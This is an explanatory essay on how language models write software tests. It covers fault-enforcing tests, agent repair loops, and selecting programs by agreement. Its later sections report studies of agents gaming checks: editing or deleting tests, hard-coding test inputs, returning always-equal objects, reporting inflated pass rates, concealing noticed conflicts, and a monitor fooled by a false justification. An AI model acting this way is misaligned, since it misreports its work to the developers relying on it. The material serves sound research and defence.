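Huang and colleagues also found that a model's own code misled it less than code written by people or other models. Switching from correct to incorrect code lowered the share of correct tests by 17.1 percentage points when the code came from elsewhere and by 8.5 points when the model had written it. The drop may be smaller because a model that has misunderstood the task will write some wrong tests whether or not it sees its code, so seeing the code does less additional harm. The experiment can't show whether this is the reason, so the smaller drop isn't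 necessarily reassuring.

### How far the result applies

The programs were short, the faults were selected to be hard to find, and each task contributed only one fault, so the 25% and 14% are not estimates of how many ordinary mistakes a model's tests will catch. Every program was faulty, so the experiment also did not measure how often the tests would reject a correct one. Even the better method missed 75% of the faults. Writing the tests in a new session hides the code, but the same model still writes both and can bring the same habits to each.

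There is less evidence from larger programs. Huang and colleagues gave models 993 tasks from real projects, but for most of them the models wrote no correct tests, partly because the code was long. In the 41 usable tasks, tests written from correct code detected 13.5% of the faults, and tests written from faulty code detected 7.1%. These tasks came without descriptions, so this part of the study does not show whether working from a description would have helped.

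The models in the Luxembourg experiment were also mostly the small, cheap members of their families. Existing evidence doesn't suggest that stronger models would be better at noticing when code and description conflict. Huang and colleagues found no strong relationship between how well a model writes code and how easily faulty code misleads it. A model that understands code well can also accurately describe what faulty code does. In the Java study by Zhao and colleagues, models that wrote a larger share of fault-detecting tests from repaired code also tended to write a larger share of fault-enforcing tests from faulty code (correlation 0.72).

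I would therefore trust the direction of the result but not its size. Different teams found the same direction in Python and Java, with both planted and natural faults. Hiding the code also takes almost no effort to try.

### Tests written without the code are often wrong

A model that can't see the code has to work out each expected result from the requirement, and often gets it wrong. Ma and Eisty (2026) studied this in *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, using ten real faults from one Java project. They compared the faulty and repaired code, described the intended behaviour in everyday language, and asked five models to write code that would produce the correct result for any input. The models saw the requirement and the names and types their code needed to compile, but not the program or any examples.

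Four of the five models agreed with the researchers' interpretation of the requirement two to three percentage points more often than with the project's actual code, which is unsurprising because the models had never seen the code. Their rate of agreement with the requirement is more useful, and it ranged from 66% for Mistral-7B to 89% for DeepSeek-V3. Every model handled a time zone lookup perfectly, but none did well on a rule that chooses a number's type by its digit count. This was a small pilot study, and its requirements may have been unusually helpful because the researchers wrote them after seeing what the repair had changed.

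*Consistency Meets Verification* (Taherkhani, DaghighFarsoodeh and colleagues, 2026) reports how often complete tests are *valid*, meaning that they pass on a correct reference program. When three models wrote tests from descriptions in a single step, 35% to 70% of the tests were valid, depending on the model and the set of tasks. GPT-5-mini's rates were 61% and 70%, so about three or four of every ten tests it wrote would have rejected a correct program.

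The researchers sorted 100 invalid tests by cause:

| Cause | Invalid tests |
|---|---|
| Required behaviour that nobody had asked for | 28 |
| Called a function or library incorrectly | 19 |
| Misunderstood the main logic | 15 |
| Misread an edge case | 12 |
| Description was ambiguous or incomplete | 12 |
| Used inputs that the task did not allow | 7 |
| Expected the wrong output format | 7 |

Some of these are easy to prevent. A test writer doesn't need the body of a function to call it correctly, only its name, its inputs and the type of its result. Having the model choose the test inputs first, then work out each expected result several times and keep the most common answer, raised the share of valid tests to between 51% and 77%. Discarding tests that disagreed with a set of sample programs raised it to between 84% and 91%, though tests and programs can contain the same mistake.

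A moderate rate of incorrect tests can spoil a large share of test suites, because one incorrect test is enough to reject a correct program. In the experiment by Huang and colleagues, 72% of the tests written from descriptions alone were correct, but only 48% of the suites contained no incorrect test. When GPT-4 wrote tests this way for the HumanEval tasks, over 99% of the incorrect ones had a wrong expected result rather than a wrong input.

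A model can write much more accurate tests when it has a more complete requirement. Haeri and Ghelichi (2026), in *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write tests from short requests for small functions, such as splitting a sum of money or comparing version numbers, without seeing the code it was testing. Its tests rejected 33% of the correct programs when it had only the request and an instruction to test invalid inputs and edge cases, but none when it also had a list of the rules the function should follow.

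The rules also helped the model find faults. Its tests caught 27 of 30 faults when it was given the rules in an ordinary paragraph, but 2 when it was told to plan the cases carefully and given no rules. Doubling the number of tests barely helped.

These results partly reflect the design of the tasks. The short requests left out rules that the final evaluation checked, so one test writer had information that the other had to guess. On algorithmic problems that were already well described, the list made no difference. It still seems better to me to complete the requirement than to ask for more tests.

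### When the code and a test disagree

An invalid test can lead an agent to break correct code if the agent is told to change the code until every test passes. Haeri and Ghelichi give the example of a function that should display an hour as "1h". A test that expects "1h 0m 0s" will push the agent to replace the correct format with a wrong one.

A rough calculation shows how common this could be. Suppose that 700 of 1,000 programs are correct, that a third of all programs fail at least one invalid test, and that valid tests catch a quarter of the wrong programs. The last two figures come from different experiments, so this is only an illustration, and it assumes that the two kinds of failure are independent.

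| | Programs | At least one test fails | A valid test reveals the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 700 | 233 | 0 |
| Wrong | 300 | 150 | 75 |
| All | 1,000 | 383 | 75 |

At least one test correctly shows what is wrong in only 75 of the 383 failing cases, about a fifth. In the rest, changing the code to pass the tests means making it match a mistake in the tests.

*TDD-Agent* (2026) notes that developers usually tell models to repair only the code, without checking whether the tests are right. Its method lets one agent revise both in a single conversation. The agent can then correct a bad test, but it can also change a good test to match bad code, as Kimi K3 did in the finite element study. Letting the agent edit tests is safe only if it must justify each new expected result from the requirement.

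Test-driven development, in which a programmer writes a failing test and then the code that makes it pass, offers some protection. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) instructs its agents to take expected results from the reported issue, "never from what the code currently returns". The agent must then run the new test before changing the code and confirm that it fails for the right reason, rather than because of, say, a missing import. An agent may claim to work this way without doing so. *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, recommends checking whether the tests existed before the code, whether they could run, and whether they failed because of the missing behaviour.

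That initial failure is good evidence when the agent is repairing a known fault, because it shows that the test reproduces the problem. It is much weaker evidence when the program is new. Before `delivery_charge` exists, a test that expects a charge of 5 for an order of 50 will fail, and so will one that expects 0. Once the model has written the faulty program, the wrong test will pass, and the sequence will look like proper test-driven development.

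When a test and the code disagree, a developer should not assume that either is right. If the test could not run because it called a function incorrectly, the developer should fix the call and leave the expected result unchanged. Otherwise, the developer should use the requirement to work out the correct result for the failing test's input, without looking at the test's expected result or the code's output. If the test checks for something nobody asked for, the developer can delete the test.

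Sometimes the requirement doesn't specify what should happen, as with the shop's voucher. Then the developer has to ask the shop and add its decision to the requirement before anyone changes the code or the test.

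## Keeping generated tests in a project

Suppose nobody notices the mistake in the free-delivery program, and the shop's developers merge the program and its three tests into their project. Months later, a customer who spent exactly 50 complains about paying for delivery. A developer changes the comparison to "greater than or equal to", and the middle test, which expects a charge of 5, fails. The developer now has to work out whether the repair broke something, because the test has passed for months and looks like a record of what the shop wanted.

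*How Do Automatically Generated Unit Tests Influence Software Maintenance?* (Shamshiri, Rojas and colleagues, 2019) points out that whenever a generated test fails, developers must decide whether the program has a fault or the test needs updating. The survey *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (2023) warned that generated tests can hinder later repairs by failing when a bug is fixed.

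The developer may also be an agent. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) advises agents to run the tests from earlier tasks before they declare a new task finished, because inherited test failures were what made later work harder. This is good advice if the earlier tests are right. But an agent that follows it after repairing the delivery program will see a test fail and may put the old comparison back.

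### Four kinds of generated test

*On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis, 2026) examines what happens to generated tests as a project changes. The researchers ran each test on a faulty version of the code and on the correct one, then grouped the tests by whether they passed or failed on each.

| Class | On the faulty code | On the correct code | Example from the delivery program |
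|---|---|---|---|
| Fault-revealing | Fails | Passes | An order of 50 should cost 0 |
| Fault-enforcing | Passes | Fails | An order of 50 should cost 5 |
| Weak | Passes | Passes | An order of 80 should cost 0 |
| Invalid | Fails | Fails | An order of 20 should cost 0 |

The model's tests for orders of 80 and 20 are both weak, though a weak test may still be useful against some other fault.

Sorting tests this way requires a correct version of the program, which a developer who has just written a faulty one doesn't have. They see only the results on the faulty code, where fault-enforcing tests and weak tests both pass.

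### Planted faults in three Python libraries

A *regression test* passes on the current code and stays in the project so that it fails if a later change breaks something. Charoosaei and colleagues generated such tests for 145 pull requests, which are code changes that developers propose, review and merge. Fifty came from SciPy (scientific computing), 50 from Qiskit (quantum computing) and 45 from pandas (data analysis). The researchers treated the merged code as correct and planted small faults in and around the functions each pull request changed, for example swapping one comparison operator for another.

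A planted fault was kept only if the project's own tests missed it, because developers would have caught any other fault before merging. A model shown the correct code also had to write, within eight attempts, at least one test that detected the fault. This removed changes that make no observable difference. Of the 60,780 planted faults, 17,538 remained.

Claude Haiku 4.5 then wrote a test for each fault. It had the code from before the pull request, the faulty code from after it, and the differences between the two, but not the correct version. It could run and revise its test for up to six rounds, stopping once the test passed on the faulty code and ran the changed lines.

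| | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault-revealing | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Fault-enforcing | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Weak | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Invalid | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |
| Fault-enforcing, as a share of tests that passed on the faulty code | 20.7% | 10.7% | 29.0% |

There were between 3.5 and 6.5 fault-enforcing tests for every fault-revealing one. The exact shares are uncertain because pull requests varied widely. For SciPy, the 95% interval for the fault-enforcing share is 8.4% to 26.2%. The shares also apply only to code with a fault that the project's tests had missed. Much of the code in ordinary work is correct, so the chance that a passing test enforces a fault is lower there than the figures in the last row.

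Between 37% and 57% of the fault-enforcing tests expected the program to raise an error. In one SciPy pull request, the planted fault inverted a check for a missing optimizer, so calling the function with its default settings failed. The model wrote a test that passed only if this call failed. A person reading the test might well have wondered why the default settings should not work.

### Why keeping only passing tests hides faults

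Most tools that generate regression tests accept a test only if it passes on the code in front of them. This rule excludes every fault-revealing test, as the delivery program shows:

1. The model reads the requirement correctly and writes a test that expects a charge of 0 for an order of 50.
2. The tool runs the test. The program returns 5, so the test fails.
3. The tool reports the failure and asks the model to repair the test. The model can change the expected charge to 5, which makes the test fault-enforcing, or change the order to 60, which makes it weak.
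4. If the test still fails after the last round, the tool discards it.

A stronger model would not solve this problem, because a fault-revealing test has to fail on the faulty code, and the tool keeps only tests that pass on it. The experiment contains fault-revealing tests only because Charoosaei and colleagues kept the tests that were still failing after the last round, instead of discarding them as usual.

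Tests that must pass on the current code can catch future mistakes but not present ones. Harman, O'Hearn and Sengupta (2025), in *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing*, call this the "Regression Only Trap". Mathews and Nagappan (2024), in *Design choices made by LLM-based test generators prevent them from finding bugs*, found the same problem in existing tools, including CoverUp and Codium CoverAgent. Given faulty code written by people, the tools could accept tests that confirmed the bugs and reject tests that revealed them.

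The alternative is to show the failing tests to someone. Becker, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta*, generated tests that passed on the existing code but failed on a proposed change. After rules and language models had filtered out likely false alarms, the team sent 41 engineers a short message asking whether the change in behaviour was intended. Eight of the messages pointed to real bugs, four of which would have caused serious failures. Engineers said dismissing a false alarm took only a few minutes.

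That seems a good result for 41 messages, but the method finds only faults in things that used to work. If the delivery program is new, no earlier version charged the right amount for an order of 50, so there is no earlier version that would pass a test that expects 0.

### How long wrong tests last

Charoosaei and colleagues followed 2,480 fault-enforcing tests through up to 49 later pull requests. At each one, they planted the same fault in the updated code and ran the test with and without it. At the end, 83% to 91% of the tests, depending on the project, still passed only when the fault was present. Most of the others dropped out because developers had rewritten the faulty lines. Only seven tests, all in pandas, began to detect their fault, after changes to the surrounding code made the fault cause a crash.

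These figures show that ordinary development rarely corrects a wrong test by accident. They don't predict how long a real mistake would survive, because the researchers put the fault back each time and nobody was trying to repair it. The projects' own tests also missed the fault in most cases. A developer-written test failed on it at some later pull request in 36.3% of the SciPy cases, 7.6% of the pandas cases and 6.1% of the Qiskit cases.

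The researchers also let faults accumulate within copies of the code, adding at most one per pull request, until some copies contained as many as 24. At the end, 83% to 92% of the faults still had a test enforcing them. The developers' tests detected 14% to 30% of the faults. This range is a lower bound because it counts a detection only if the same test also failed when the fault was present alone. The upper bound is 34% to 57%.

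These rates are low partly because they cover only faults that the project's tests had already missed. In SciPy and Qiskit, the developers' tests had caught more than half of the testable faults originally planted. The simulation was also deliberately harsh in merging a faulty change and a matching wrong test at every opportunity, which few teams would do.

### Artificial faults and no reviewer

A program planted the faults by changing operators, constants and return values, so they did not come from the model misunderstanding the task. The experiment measures how often a model copies a fault from the code into its tests, but not how often it misreads a task the same way when it writes both the code and the tests.

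Real faults may also give a less lopsided result. In Zhao and colleagues' Java study of faults from real projects, tests written from faulty code enforced the fault only 1.3 times as often as they detected it. The repair rounds may explain part of the difference, since they push failing tests towards the code's behaviour. But the two studies also used different models and languages, and Zhao and colleagues did not aim one test at each fault. Charoosaei and colleagues call for an experiment that drops the requirement that tests pass.

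Nobody reviewed the generated tests, so the results apply to a team that merges whatever the model writes. Harman and colleagues explain that at Meta, by contrast, an engineer must confirm that each generated test should pass before it enters the code. They consider the small delay worthwhile because a wrong test creates a false sense of security.

It is unclear how many wrong tests such a review would remove. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) found that developers are poor at recognising correct expected results and too confident in their judgments. In the EvoSuite experiments by Fraser and colleagues, participants seemed to spend most of their time working out what the tool had produced. A reviewer should start from the requirement, as should a developer settling a disagreement between a test and the code.

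### Agent-written tests in real projects

Tests written by coding agents are now common in real projects, but there is little evidence on how many are wrong. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) compared 18,375 merged pull requests that showed traces of a coding agent with 95,759 that did not, from the same 391 Java projects. For changes of similar size in the same project, pull requests with traces of an agent were about 7 to 10 percentage points more likely to add a test, 5 to 8 points less likely to modify an existing test, and 1 to 4 points less likely to delete one.

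Projects that rely on agents may therefore add tests faster than they revise them, which would leave wrong expected results in place longer. The study did not measure whether expected results were correct, so it can't confirm this. It did find that 6.4% of agents' new tests contained no check at all, compared with 10.6% for the other group.

Agents also tend to overlook tests that pass. Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking, Stale, or Missing?*, gave agents 314 real code changes and asked them to find and update the affected tests. The agents mostly ran the tests and repaired whatever failed. They did worst on tests that still passed but no longer checked the changed behaviour properly, with an average F1 score of about 36%, where 100% means finding every such test and flagging no others. One such test removed line breaks before comparing two texts, so it kept passing after developers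 changed where the line breaks should go. A fault-enforcing test is a different problem, but it also passes, so an agent that works this way has no reason to look at it until someone repairs the fault.

Sometimes a generated test is the only test of the new code. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (Milanese et al., 2026) found that existing tests ran 61.5% of the lines that agents added in Java but only 27.0% in Python. If existing tests never run a line, they cannot expose a wrong expected result in the generated test for it.

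Judging tests by their form doesn't help much. *Beyond Test Presence* (Jhanglani, Desai and colleagues, 2026) compared 179,732 test files written by agents with 24,941 written by people. The agents' tests used almost twice the variety of edge cases, such as empty lists and zeros, and 85.4% of their assertions were strong, compared with 88.1% in the tests written by people. But under the study's rules, an assertion that compares a result with an exact value counts as strong even if that value is wrong.

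### Recording current behaviour on purpose

Sometimes a developer wants a test to copy what the code does. When *refactoring*, which means reorganising code without changing its behaviour, the developer needs to know whether anything changed by accident. freeCodeCamp's *characterization tests before refactoring legacy code* phrases the question as "Did I preserve the behavior that already mattered?" The old program is the right oracle for that question, even where it departs from the original requirement, because customers or other programs may depend on what it does.

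Michael Feathers calls tests that record what code currently does *characterization tests*. In his method, as *quote characterization tests* (2016) reproduces it, the programmer writes an assertion that is sure to fail, reads the actual result from the failure message, and changes the test to expect that result. A model goes through much the same steps when a tool makes it revise a test until it passes, but a programmer who follows Feathers's method knows that the expected result came from the code. A programming book from Packt warns readers that they might also record buggy behaviour with such tests.

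The method suits code that people already use and have reason to trust, because new code has no established behaviour to preserve. The developer should record the behaviour before changing anything. In the experiment by Charoosaei and colleagues, the faults were all in the new version. In 99.8% of the cases they could compare, the code from before the pull request did not behave as the fault-enforcing test required. Tests recorded from that earlier code would not have contained these mistakes.

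A test that records current behaviour should be labelled as one, so that nobody later takes it for a requirement. The name matters too. Understand Legacy Code's *What's the difference between Regression Tests, Characterization Tests, and Approval Tests?* objects to the older term "golden master" because it suggests that nobody should touch the recorded result. A clear label states where the expected result came from and whether anyone has checked it:

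```
# Recorded from the live program before the refactoring.
# Nobody has checked this charge against the requirement.
def test_current_charge_for_order_of_50():
    assert delivery_charge(50) == 5
```

If this test fails during the refactoring, the developer knows that the charge has changed and can undo the accidental change. If it fails after someone has deliberately repaired the threshold, they can see from the comment that they should check the requirement before undoing the repair. Keeping such tests in their own folder also lets developers give an agent different instructions for them. The agent might propose a new expected result for a recorded test when the requirement supports one, but leave alone any test that a person has confirmed.

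After the refactoring, the team can check the recorded results that still matter against the requirement, rename those tests, and delete the rest.

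## Agents that write and run their own tests while fixing software

A coding agent also writes temporary tests while it fixes a bug. Even if these tests never become part of the project, they matter because the agent uses their results to decide when the fix is finished.

### How an agent decides that it has finished

Suppose the shop passes on the complaint from the customer who spent exactly 50, and asks an agent to deal with it. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *To Run or Not to Run*, describe the usual loop as inspecting the code, proposing a patch (a change to the code), running tests and revising. Here it might go as follows:

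1. The agent reads the complaint and finds `delivery_charge`.
2. It edits the comparison.
3. It writes a short script that calls the function with an order of 50, and runs it.
4. If the result looks wrong, it revises the code or the script and tries again.
5. If the result looks right, it submits the patch and reports that the fault is fixed.

In step 5 the agent applies its own stopping rule. It has chosen which inputs to run, which results count as right and how many passes are enough.

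A pass can become less informative when the agent keeps revising its patch and rerunning its tests. Suppose the tests catch half of all wrong patches, and an agent that has misunderstood the issue keeps trying new wrong patches until one passes. If each patch has the same independent chance of passing, 50% of these agents will get a pass on the first attempt and 94% by the fourth. But an agent may also use a failed test to correct a real mistake, so the value of the final pass depends on how often each of these happens.

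The code an agent submits may not be the version that last passed its tests. In the finite element study, Hamdi and colleagues found that in 15 of the 249 failed submissions, the agent had changed its program after testing it and submitted the new version untested.

### Whether the tests help agents solve more issues

Researchers often study this loop on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. The agent receives the issue and the code as it stood at the time. After it submits a patch, the benchmark runs hidden tests for the issue, along with existing tests that should still pass.

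*Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5,000 runs on these issues. In 3,000 of those runs, six models used a standard prompt that recommended testing edge cases and left the rest to the model.

| Model | Issues on which it wrote a test file | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.6% | 74.4% |
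| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.0% | 74.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.4% | 71.8% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.6% | 63.4% |
| MiniMax M2 | 98.6% | 61.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 88.4% | 60.0% |

GPT-5.2 almost never wrote a test file and still solved nearly as many issues as the best model. Chen and colleagues counted only new test files, so GPT-5.2 may also have run the project's existing tests or typed quick checks at the command line.

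In these files, the models wrote 44,196 statements that print a value and 8,796 assertions, about five to one. These counts exclude GPT-5.2, which wrote too few to compare. An assertion states the expected result before the program runs, whereas with a printed value the model looks at the output and decides whether it seems right. This is closer to self-verification than to a test with an oracle. For example, an agent that had misread the shop's threshold would print a charge of 5 for an order of 50 and see nothing wrong.

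In the other 2,000 runs, Chen and colleagues told two models to write at least one new test file and two others to write none. GPT-5.2 started writing test files on 93% of the issues and solved 359, the same number as before, but it solved 27 issues it had previously failed and failed 27 it had previously solved. Gemini 3 Pro, also told to write tests, solved 5 fewer. Without new test files, DeepSeek solved 9 fewer issues and read 33% less text per issue, and Kimi solved 13 fewer and read 49% less. None of the differences in issues solved was statistically significant.

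That doesn't prove the tests were useless. For Kimi, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 6.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.2. Each model also tried each issue only once per prompt, so some of the swaps may be due to chance.

Lin and colleagues went further and stopped agents from running the project's code at all. The share of issues that Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex solved fell by only 1.25 percentage points on average, again not a significant difference. Both agents may have seen some of these well-known issues in training, which would make running the code look less necessary than it is on new work. Lin and colleagues tried to rule this out with an older open model, but it solved only about 10% of the issues whether or not it could run the code.

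These experiments measure how useful the tests are to the agent. In the formula for what a pass is worth, they concern *a*, the share of patches that are correct, not *c* or *f*, which determine how much the user can learn from a pass. A test that leaves the agent's success rate unchanged may or may not help a user tell good patches from bad ones.

### Passing tests that say nothing about the fault

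Xu and Wu (2026), in *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents*, studied what each passing test was evidence for. In their example, an agent repairs a fault in how software formats dates for different countries, then writes a test that checks that the output is a string. The test passes, but it would have passed before the repair too.

To measure how common this is, they recorded the tests that GPT-5.6 Sol ran while repairing 110 real faults, then reran each test on the original faulty code and on the developers' repair. The table covers the 2,548 tests that passed on the agent's patch and that they could run on the other two versions.

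| On the faulty code | On the developers' repair | Checks | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Passes | 1,007 | 39.5% |
| Fails | Fails | 370 | 14.5% |
| Passes | Passes | 1,141 | 44.8% |
| Passes | Fails | 30 | 1.2% |

The last two rows make up 46% of the passes, and none of those passes is evidence that the agent fixed the fault. In 23.8% of ordinary runs, the agent submitted a patch with no better evidence than this. Even a patch that changed nothing would pass such checks, and in *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?*, Chong, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) found empty patches among the failures of three smaller or older models.

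The 30 checks in the last row are fault-enforcing tests. Such tests are much rarer here than in the regression-test experiment by Charoosaei and colleagues, probably because an agent that starts from a bug report is told that the current behaviour is wrong.

The 370 checks that reject the developers' repair are harder to interpret. Xu and Wu attribute them to details of how the agent wrote its patch, such as a test that requires wording the developers did not use. But if the agent misread the issue and wrote both the patch and the test accordingly, the test could also reject the developers' repair, and rerunning the tests can't show which explanation is right.

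Xu and Wu also tried telling the agent, each time its test passed, whether that test also passed on the faulty code. The share of runs that ended without relevant evidence fell to 13.6%, compared with 21.4% when the agent got only a general reminder to consider what its test covered. Rerunning the tests on the faulty code took a median of 11 seconds per repair. With a related model, GPT-5.6 Terra, the reminder alone worked about as well as this feedback.

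The agent did not solve detectably more issues with this feedback, which fits the results of Chen and colleagues. But the quality of the evidence helped predict which patches were right. Given one successful and one unsuccessful run, a statistical model using only information about the task picked the successful one 52% of the time. Adding information about what the passing tests had shown raised this to 69%. So running an agent's new test on the old code can help a user judge the patch, even if it does little to help the agent.

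### How often passing patches are wrong

A test that fails on the old code and passes on the new can still be too narrow. In *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*, Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2025) call a patch overfitted if it passes the generated tests but fails the developers' hidden tests or breaks something that worked before. They had the same model write a patch and, separately, a test based on the issue and the old code, then compared the two on 449 issues.

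With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 50 of the 229 patches that passed the generated test (21.8%) were wrong. With GPT-4o, 58 of 176 (33.0%) were wrong. Both models are old. Ahmed and colleagues did not determine how often the test was at fault rather than the patch.

They next let the model revise whatever had failed, for up to 15 rounds. With Claude, this produced 22 more patches that passed, but 14 of them (64%) were wrong. These issues were presumably harder, so the loop doesn't account for all of the higher error rate. Still, a pass after repeated revision was much weaker evidence of a correct patch than a pass on the first attempt. Telling the model only that the test had failed, without showing it the test, didn't solve the problem.

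One of the issues was that a Django admin page displayed stored data with the wrong quotation marks. The generated test checked a single value. After revision, the patch converted that value correctly but showed an empty placeholder whenever the conversion failed. It passed the generated test but failed the developers' test, which also included data that could not be converted and should still have appeared on the page.

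Newer agents also submit many wrong patches after their tests pass. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested ten models and found that 59% of their failed submissions followed a clean test run, ranging from 47% to 77% by model. This is a false acceptance rate, the share of wrong patches that passed, whereas Ahmed and colleagues report the share of passing patches that were wrong. If 70% of patches were correct and 95% of those passed, a false acceptance rate of 59% would mean that about 79% of passing patches were correct.

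In *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark where agents add features to a project in stages, a passing self-written test was an even weaker sign that the code was correct. In comparisons between attempts at the same stage of the same task, 52.9% of those that ended with a passing self-written test also passed the hidden tests, against 47.9% of those that ended with a failing one. When a stage followed one that had gone wrong and ended with a passing self-written test, it was correct only 24.5% of the time. The agents rarely noticed their own earlier mistakes. If the old code and the new tests rest on the same wrong assumption, the tests can pass even though the code is wrong.

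### When people supply the tests

In *TDFlow*, Han, Maddikayala and colleagues (2025) tested how well agents do when they don't have to write the tests. In their system, separate agents propose patches and investigate failures, and none of them may edit the tests. When people wrote the tests, the system solved 94.3% of the SWE-bench Verified issues it could run, compared with 68.0% when Claude 4 Sonnet wrote them.

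The comparison makes the human-written tests look somewhat better than they are, because the benchmark uses the same tests to decide whether an issue is solved. The agents could therefore work directly towards passing the final evaluation. The 94.3% shows that agents are very good at satisfying the tests they are given, but it doesn't show how many of their patches would pass tests they hadn't seen.

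The system did almost as well, at 93.3%, on issues where every generated test was valid, meaning that each test failed on the old code and passed on the developers' repair. Some of those issues may have been easier, but the result suggests that who wrote a test matters less than whether its expected results are right. Han and colleagues attribute the 68% mainly to their ban on editing tests, which leaves the system no way to correct a test that starts out wrong.

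An agent that sees the acceptance tests may also build only what they check. In *Building to the Test* (2026), agents were asked to write a software library. When they could run the tests as they worked, they put the tested behaviour into a throwaway demonstration program and left the library unused or missing.

### Agents that change, delete or special-case tests

An agent can also pass by interfering with the check. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) distinguishes between changing the tests or their expected results, changing the software that runs them, and writing code that works only for the visible tests.

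*Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair* (2026) describes an agent replacing a check that a value equals 5 with one that accepts almost any value. In another case, after several failed attempts to repair a test, the agent removed it from the suite and reported a 100% pass rate for the remaining tests.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures how often agents cheat by changing the tests in existing benchmarks so that they contradict the task. For example, a task might ask for a function that recognises prime numbers, while a test requires the function to classify 7 as not prime. An agent can pass only by cheating, so the pass rate is the rate of cheating. GPT-5 passed 76% of the time on SWE-bench issues with one altered expected result, despite instructions to stop and report a flawed test. On short programming problems altered in the same way, it passed 2.9%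 of the time.

The Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests. GPT-5 and o3 sometimes edited them, but they also wrote code that detected the test's input, counted how often the test had called it, or returned an object that compared as equal to anything.

Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, ran a similar experiment with newer models on 20 small tasks, each with four correct tests and one that contradicted the task description. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86% of its runs, Qwen3.7-Plus in 69% and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 65%, while Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never did. The three models that cheated noticed the conflict in their reasoning in 95% of cases but clearly disclosed it in only 27%.

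These rates reflect the instructions as much as the models. Agents were prompted to follow the description, but were also told that the task would be accepted when all tests passed. After Ozer and Nti added one sentence giving the description priority, no agent cheated in 280 further runs, including runs by two models that had previously cheated 69% and 100% of the time.

Rates on other tasks also vary widely. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found rates between 0% and 13.9% on tasks that an agent could also complete honestly. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) reports that rule-breaking on five agent benchmarks generally rose with successive model releases before GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, but that the rates depend on which exploits each task allows. None of these figures estimates how often agents tamper with tests in ordinary work, where most tests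 don't contradict the task.

### Restrictions on what the agent can change

Zhong and colleagues tried the first three restrictions in the table, and Ozer and Nti the other two.

| Restriction | Effect on cheating | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the tests | Fell to almost zero | Agents also solved fewer ordinary issues |
| Let the agent read the tests but not edit them | Stopped edits | Code written to fit particular tests still passed |
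| Let the agent stop and report a flawed task | GPT-5 fell from 54% to 9%, o3 from 49% to 12% | Much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1 |
| State that the description takes priority | Fell to zero | Shown only on small tasks |
| Say that a person will review every change | No clear effect | |

The restrictions work best together, because an agent that is not allowed to edit a wrong test needs some honest way to deal with it. Han and colleagues blocked edits, limited file access, and repeatedly reminded the agent to solve the underlying issue. Three programmers reviewed all 800 runs with human-written tests and found seven cases of cheating.

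A sensible arrangement lets the agent add its own tests but not change existing ones, and runs the existing tests from a clean copy after the agent submits its work. If a changed requirement makes an old test wrong, the agent can separately propose a new expected result and explain why. Using a clean copy also catches deleted tests and altered settings, without anyone having to judge the agent's motives.

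Using another model to detect cheating is less dependable. The monitors that Zhong and colleagues tested caught 86% to 89% of cheating on short problems but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench issues. In one case, Claude Opus 4.1 cited "backward compatibility" to justify behaviour that contradicted the task, and the monitor accepted the explanation.

### Telling tampering from a shared error

Tampering and honest misunderstanding can produce programs that behave identically. Suppose a person writes a test that wrongly expects a charge of 5 for an order of 50, and the agent can't edit it. An agent that has understood the requirement could still pass by adding a special case:

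```
def delivery_charge(total):
    if total == 50:
        return 5
    if total >= 50:
        return 0
    return 5
```

This program charges the same as the original faulty one for every order, so no test can distinguish the two. The difference is visible in the code, where the added line contains the test's input and has no basis in the requirement. The log will probably also show a test failing just before the line was added, which doesn't happen when the fault is a misread threshold.

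Agents sometimes submit work even though their own output still shows a failing test. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* examined 300 failed submissions. In at least 43 of them, the agent's output named a test that later failed in the evaluation, and the agent's last mention of that test still reported a failure. A rule that blocks submission while a relevant test is failing would catch these cases, provided the agent can report a test it believes to be wrong.

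Neither this rule nor a ban on editing tests would stop an agent that has misread the requirement. To catch its mistake, someone has to work out the expected results from the requirement without relying on the agent's interpretation.

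## Using self-written tests to select answers and train models

A model can write a hundred programs for the same task and a few hundred tests, and a computer can run every program on every test. Nobody knows in advance which programs or tests are right, but the pattern of passes and failures may show which ones are. Developers can use that pattern to choose which program to deliver, and researchers use it to produce rewards for further training.

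### Choosing a program by agreement

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *CodeT*, described the method on which many later ones build:

1. The model writes 100 programs from the task description.
2. In separate requests that don't contain the programs, the same model writes up to 500 tests.
3. A computer runs every program on every test.
4. Programs that pass exactly the same tests form a group.
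5. Each group's score is the number of programs in it times the number of tests they pass. Any program from the highest-scoring group becomes the answer.

The method assumes that programs can be wrong in many different ways, so wrong programs should rarely agree with one another.

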